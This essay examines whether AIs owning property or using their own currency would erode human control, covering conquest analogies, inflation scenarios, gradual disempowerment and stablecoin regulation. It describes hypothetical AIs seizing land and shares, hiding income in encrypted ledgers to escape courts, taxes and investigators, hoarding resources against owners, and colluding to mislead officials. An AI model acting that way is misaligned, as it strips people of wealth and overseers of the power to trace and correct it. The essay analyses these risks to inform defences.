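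These cases show that conquerors seldom take everything, but they also suggest that those who keep something tend to be useful to the conquerors. The Spanish kept the Aztec royals on because people already obeyed them, and Tlaxcala had fought on the Spanish side. A superintelligence might need a few such intermediaries, but it would hardly need all eight billion people.

Assadi's discussion of the Cherokees is more worrying than he intends. He considers Thomas Jefferson's plan for them economically rational, but it would have left them with perhaps a tenth of their land. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which would need less land, and to sell the rest under some pressure. Andrew Jackson later broke the treaties and forced them out. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as wrong, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.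 He may be right, but the United States took most of the western land anyway.

He accepts that Tasmania comes closest to what people fear from AI. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology, though historians dispute how much. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no government to negotiate with. Settlers killed many Tasmanians, and the authorities removed most survivors to another island, where nearly all died. Descendants survive, partly through women whom seal hunters had taken as wives.

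Assadi sees two differences from the AI case. The gap in technology was enormous from the first meeting, and the two peoples had never lived under the same property law. Filan points out that the first difference may disappear with time. Only the shared law would then protect human property, and shared law has failed to protect owners before. German Jews lived under the same property law as their neighbours until the Nazi government took nearly everything they owned. Other Germans kept their houses and businesses, and many bought Jewish ones cheaply.

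Assadi invokes the pastor Martin Niemöller, whose best-known lines begin "first they came", as a model of how AIs would reason about a robbery of humans. But he also recounts that Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it targeted members of his own congregation. Niemöller's example is therefore poor evidence that bystanders see the danger in time. AIs might see further ahead than he did, but they might also conclude, correctly, that they were not in danger.

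Assadi's argument still has some value. He doesn't offer it as a guarantee, since he puts the risk of human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. The argument seems strongest where many AIs of different strengths own property alongside people, and weak where a few equally strong AIs own it separately from people.

### A safe deed and a worthless dollar

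Assadi, Yudkowsky and Lermen all argue about property, but none of them distinguishes it from money. An AI could refuse to sell anything for dollars without stealing from anyone or breaking any convention about ownership, because a dollar, unlike a deed to a piece of land, doesn't give its owner a right to any particular thing. The owner can only expect that somebody will sell something for it.

Money can lose its value even when property rights survive, as happened in Germany in 1923. By November, a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Nobody had confiscated people's savings in marks, but those savings bought almost nothing, while people who owned farms and factories kept their property. A form of money can also stay in use after property is seized. People in Mexico used cacao beans as small change before the Spanish conquest, and went on using them for centuries after the Spanish had taken the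 gold and much of the land.

AIs could combine the two in four ways, with very different results for people who had put their wealth in different places:

| What AIs do | Dollar savings | Shares | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour titles and accept dollars | Keep their value but fall behind | Grow with the companies | Keeps its value or gains |
| Honour titles but refuse dollars | Lose most of their value | Hold up if the company earns what AIs accept | Holds up, with rent in machine currency |
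| Accept dollars but seize property | Might survive | Lost | Lost |
| Do neither | Nearly worthless | Lost | Lost |

If AIs honour all the money and property humans hold, shareholders do best. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold. The same sum in a bank would earn only interest, leaving its owner with enough to get by on for a while but roughly a hundredth of what the shareholder had. People without savings could stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth, and American governments already redistribute about 25 per cent of income. Alexander warns that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and that savings would help them through it.

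Alexander's figure assumes that today's shares keep pace with the economy. They might not if AIs founded the companies that accounted for most of the growth. Mowshowitz argues that AIs allowed to own capital would end up with all of it, even if they respected every human claim, because they would invest better. Suppose AIs began with 1 per cent of all capital and earned 20 per cent a year, while people earned 10 per cent, and both reinvested everything. AIs would own half of all capital after about 53 years. People would by then be more than 150 times richer than at the start, but their share of capital would still be shrinking.

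If AIs honoured property titles but refused dollars, savers would lose the most. Suppose people spend $1,000 a year on 1,000 goods, of which AIs sell 900 and other people sell 100. If the AIs stop taking dollars, people have the same $1,000 to spend on only 100 goods, and prices rise tenfold. A bank balance of $25,000 then buys what $2,500 used to. Pensions and bonds that pay a fixed number of dollars lose the same share of their value, while mortgages become much easier to pay off. Deposit insurance wouldn't help, because it covers a number of dollars, not their purchasing power. A government could limit the price rise by taking dollars out of circulation, or prevent it by taxing the AIs in dollars if it could still collect the tax.

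In this case, what shareholders could buy from AIs would depend on which currency their companies earned. A firm that sold electricity to AIs could pay dividends in machine currency, which its owners could spend on what the AIs made, while a chain of barber shops would earn only dollars.

AIs would have a motive to honour dollars even if they took land and shares. Land can hold a solar farm, and shares in a chip maker come with control of its factories, but AIs would lose little by leaving a bank balance alone if its owner couldn't buy much with it. AIs that already used dollars among themselves would also want to keep the currency stable. Savings would still be at risk, because a bank's main assets are loans, and many of those loans are secured by houses that the borrowers would no longer own. Nothing would stop AIs that had seized the houses from emptying the accounts as well.

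Landowners would be the least exposed to a collapse of the dollar, because they could ask for rent in whatever currency AIs used. AIs need land and can't make more of it on Earth, which would push up the rent for as long as they respected the deeds, but would also give them more reason to stop respecting them.

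## What a separate AI currency would do to human control

Landowners who collected rent in machine currency might stay rich, but their government would lose some of the control that money gives it. Governments use money to stop crimes, raise revenue, follow suspects and slow down an overheating economy. Shoppers also influence what gets made, mostly without meaning to, because producers make more of whatever people buy. These forms of control depend on people and companies needing human money, and on the banks that handle it obeying human courts.

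### Controls that run through money

Suppose a court learns that an AI-run company is paying hackers to break into a power station's computers. If the company keeps its money in a bank, the court can have the bank freeze the account the same day. The court can have dollar stablecoins frozen too. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains, the GENIUS Act, the American law on stablecoins, requires issuers to freeze or block tokens on a lawful order from a court, the police or another competent authority.

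If the company paid in machine currency, the court might find nobody to send the order to. It could still catch the hackers if they tried to swap their tokens for dollars at an exchange that obeyed the law, or have the police cut off the company's data centre or take its chips. But the data centre might also be running thousands of other agents, some for hospitals, and the company might have copies of itself abroad. A court can freeze an account on suspicion and unfreeze it a week later, but it would probably shut down a data centre only in an emergency, so AIs could get away with many smaller offences.

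To tax a company's income, officials have to find out what it earned, value it and collect a share. The income needn't be in dollars. Americans who barter already owe tax on the dollar value of what they receive, and tokens that traded openly for dollars would be easy to value. But if AIs kept their accounts on a private ledger and seldom bought dollars, the tax office might neither see the income nor have a price for it. It could instead tax something physical, such as electricity. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so a tax of $10 per megawatt-hour would raise about $8.8 million. Electricity use on that scale is hard to hide, but a data centre that barely broke even would owe as much as a very profitable one that used the same amount.

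Payment records also show investigators who is working with whom. If two AI systems from rival developers started sending each other large sums for no obvious reason, someone should find out why. A machine currency wouldn't necessarily hide such payments. Anyone can read the public blockchains that carry most cryptocurrencies, so tokens on them are easier to trace than banknotes. But AIs that wanted to keep people out could encrypt the records. Investigators would then have to rely on evidence such as network traffic, power use and chip deliveries.

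Central banks would lose control more gradually. When prices rise too fast, a central bank raises interest rates, which makes loans more expensive, so people and companies spend less. It can't do this to loans in a currency it doesn't issue. Ecuador gave up this control when it adopted the US dollar in 2000. Suppose AIs do 60 per cent of all spending, borrow only in machine currency and keep bidding up the price of copper and electricity to build data centres. To cut total spending by 1 per cent, the central bank would have to cut everyone else's by 2.5 per cent, raising interest rates enough that families put off buying houses. The government could instead limit the building of data centres by refusing planning permission or connections to the grid.

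AIs could weaken consumers' influence over what gets made while still using dollars. A steel mill sells to whoever pays most, so if AIs had more dollars than people did, the mill would make steel for data centres before it made any for flats. A separate currency might protect people from this, because a mill owner who needed dollars would have no reason to accept tokens that nobody would exchange for them. The protection would last only while the tokens stayed hard to exchange and people still owned the mill.

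### Whether economies serve people because they need them

Economies serve people partly because people buy things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures also serve people because they need people to keep running. An employer who treats workers badly may lose them, and a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. As AI takes over the work, these reasons weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power. People earn a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can neglect its citizens, as some governments that live on oil revenue do. It also has less reason to respond when voters ask it to fix the economy.

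*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a possible future in which machines can sustain and expand an economy without people. People would lose the leverage that trade gave them and might be unable to bargain even for their own survival. The machine economy's waste or resource use could then endanger them, although no single person or company had chosen that result.

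David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks people could go from essential producers to "meddlesome parasites" even if every AI faithfully follows its operators' goals, according to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent.

People could lose their influence without a machine currency, even if every price stayed in dollars. But the main replies to the argument depend on human institutions tracking what AIs own and earn, which a machine currency would make harder.

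Tom Davidson, whose model of software progress Assadi used, replies in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages but will still own capital, which AIs can invest for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them. Failing that, governments can tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. He still expects a bad outcome, with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals, is about ten times more likely than a future in which AIs do as their makers intended and everyone loses power anyway.

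The tax could move a lot of income to people if the tax office could collect it. Suppose AIs earn 80 per cent of all income and people earn 20 per cent. A 50 per cent tax on AI income, paid out to people, would leave people with 60 per cent of the total. If AIs earned three-quarters of their income in a currency that the tax office couldn't see, the tax would raise only 10 per cent of the total and leave people with 30 per cent.

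*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes AI-run companies called A-corps, also relies on taxes and on people's power to vote and regulate. It adds that taxes might distort AIs' behaviour less than ours. People may work less if they keep less of their pay, but an AI may have no use for time off. An AI could still avoid the tax by asking to be paid in machine currency.

Davidson also doubts that competition would lead AIs to own capital, because an owner who lets AIs run a business unsupervised can compete just as hard and still keep the profits. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter makes a similar point about today's shareholders, who often have little idea what their companies are doing but still get the profits. The commenter also asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold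 statues of AI gods. Earlier in the exchange, one of the paper's authors had told the commenter that the assumption about AI rights would probably be the first of the assumptions behind this kind of optimism to fail.

Human owners would want profits they could spend and would object if their AIs hoarded tokens instead. Davidson sketches a future in which they might not object. Hundreds of companies sell AIs that mostly do as they're told but spend some resources on their own projects, and people gradually come to see nothing wrong with that. Those who still object use fewer AIs and fall behind. A machine currency could start easily in such a world, since the AIs would already be keeping part of what they earned.

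### Finance that nobody understands

Harari worries that people could keep their formal powers over finance but no longer understand what they were in charge of. In a May 2024 talk at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, he guessed that perhaps 1 per cent of people really understand how the financial system works, according to The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024). He asked what would happen if AI made finance so complicated that nobody understood it, including presidents and central bankers. He said this would be "the end of democracy", because voters could no longer hold anyone accountable for financial decisions, which he considers a very large part of politics.

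Harari made the same point at Davos by comparing people with horses, in remarks that Digital Watch transcribed. A horse can see one person give another a few shiny coins for it, but it can't understand what the coins are. Harari thinks people could be in the horse's position in ten years.

If only 1 per cent of people understand finance today, democracy already functions with little public understanding of the subject. Voters mostly judge governments by results, such as prices and jobs. But they rely on somebody being able to explain a crisis. After the 2008 crash, investigators could examine the mortgage investments at its centre and show what had gone wrong. If only AIs could do this, officials would have to trust an AI's explanation. They could compare answers from several AIs made by different developers, which would help unless the AIs had a common interest in misleading them.

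AIs could build a system like this in dollars, without their own currency. That might be worse for people, because their pensions would be part of it.

Harari wants strong institutions to supervise AI, and he wants governments and banks to keep creating money. He dislikes Bitcoin because he sees it as money built on distrust of those institutions, and a currency that AIs created to escape governments would deserve the same criticism. At Davos he asked what other countries should do if the United States let AIs become legal persons and those AIs invented financial devices too complex for humans to regulate. A country could open its markets to them, or it could block them and cut itself off from the American financial system. It might also let AI agents trade but keep their money separate from everyone else's.

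### Fencing off AI trade

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, explores this possibility. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another, and it classifies these economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether people design the economy on purpose or it emerges as more agents start trading. Permeability is how freely money and goods, and with them crises, can pass between the AI economy and the human one.

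A laboratory market where agents trade with play money is designed and almost sealed off from the human economy. Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings was also designed, but it was permeable because the agents spent real dollars on real goods, such as bicycles. If agents simply start trading across the internet in dollars, they will join the human economy through a permeable market that nobody designed. The researchers think we are roughly heading toward this. If AIs instead drifted into using their own currency, they might create an economy that nobody designed and that people found hard to enter.

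Speed is one of the main dangers of an AI economy that is permeable, or open to the human one. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and many researchers blame automated trading programs. AI agents trading in dollars could cause a bigger crash before anyone had time to step in. Some researchers suggest that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the human economy.

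Suppose a city gives 10,000 residents' agents 100 credits each to bid for time on the city's computers. Each resident can cash in up to 5 credits a month, at a dollar each. If a bidding war makes the credits nearly worthless, the city pays out at most $50,000 that month. No bank fails, because no bank has lent money against credits. But a clinic whose agent had run out of credits might be unable to run its software. The limit on conversion would contain financial losses but wouldn't prevent this kind of disruption, so it would protect people less as they came to depend more on agents.

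The limit would also make bidding fairer, because if people could buy unlimited currency with dollars, the rich would outbid everyone else. The researchers suggest giving every user's agent the same amount. If two agents want the same holiday rental, one can let the other have it in return for a payment, then spend the payment on something its user wants more. But even with equal budgets, a more capable agent might bid more cleverly.

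The researchers acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. But people tend to get around partial barriers. Players of online games have long sold game gold for dollars against the rules, and people would probably do the same with credits once the credits were worth enough. No single government or company can decide how permeable the whole AI economy is, either. If one city limits conversion and a neighboring city doesn't, trade may move to the neighboring city.

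A designed currency could also make AI trade easier to monitor. Agents would have to register before using it, and a tamper-proof ledger would record what they did. The researchers propose that AI monitors flag odd trades as they happen, a second automated system suspend suspicious payments or accounts, and human experts review only the hardest cases. They also raise the option of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. But AIs would do most of the monitoring, and they might miss fraud by systems cleverer than themselves or choose to overlook it. Chaffer would have panels of people review disputed penalties, but the panels could act only after someone had noticed a problem.

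### Who issues the currency

The city's credits would really be human money under another name, since people would issue them. A currency that AIs issued could be just as separate from the dollar and would leave people with far less control:

| | Credits that humans issue | Currency that AIs issue |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | The human issuer decides | AIs decide |
| Freezing | The issuer can freeze any balance | People can freeze it only where it meets human money |
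| Records | The issuer and its auditors can read them | People can read them only if AIs allow it |
| Exchange for dollars | The issuer sets a limit | Depends on who will trade, unless a government can block exchanges |
| A crash | The limit contains direct losses | Anyone who holds the tokens loses |

The issuer keeps these advantages only while agents want its credits. They want the city's credits because the city accepts only those credits for time on its computers, just as rice farmers wanted Gallieni's francs because he accepted only francs for the tax. If agents could get computing time from an AI-owned data centre, they could ignore the credits. They could also settle debts with one another in IOUs. A government that still controlled the power, chips and buildings could make AIs use its currency, but a government that had lost control of them couldn't regain it by issuing a new currency.

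### Who may hold an AI's money

American regulators are beginning to settle who can hold dollars for an AI, though they haven't written their rules mainly with AI in mind. In June 2026, FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crimes office) and four other regulators proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to identify their customers much as banks do. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited comments until 21 August. An issuer would have to collect a customer's name, address, identification number, and date of birth (or formation date, for an organisation) before opening an account, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoins* (2026).

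An AI agent has no date of birth, and it has no formation date unless someone sets up a company for it. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Bank-Like Customer Identification Program Rules Proposed for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would also treat an individual as a customer if they open an account for an entity that is not a legal person. The existing rule for banks gives a civic club as an example. The wording seems to fit an AI agent too, with a human's name on the account.

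Under the proposal, merely owning a stablecoin, or dealing with the issuer only through a smart contract, wouldn't make someone a customer. An agent that received USDC from another agent might therefore never have to identify itself to the issuer. The issuer would still have to freeze the tokens on a lawful order, so the agent could lose access to them even if it stayed anonymous. The GENIUS Act's requirements take effect in January 2027, according to Pratt (2026).

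State lawmakers have gone further and tried to stop AI systems from owning anything. A company, a river in New Zealand and certain gods in India can be legal persons, as Harari noted at Davos, but humans make the decisions for them. An AI that became a legal person could run its own bank account. Since 2022, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills that declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or do something related. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. However, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House passed its bill in March by 94 votes to 2.

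Two Missouri bills deal with money directly. One would deny AI systems the status of owner or controller of any property, including financial accounts, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) reports that the other would stop them from owning digital assets.

Neither bill could stop a program from holding a cryptographic key. A Missouri court would refuse to treat the coins as the AI's property, and its developer or user might be able to claim them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AIs may own, as one way to keep people influential. But an AI that can't legally own dollars has another reason to save in something courts can't give to someone else.
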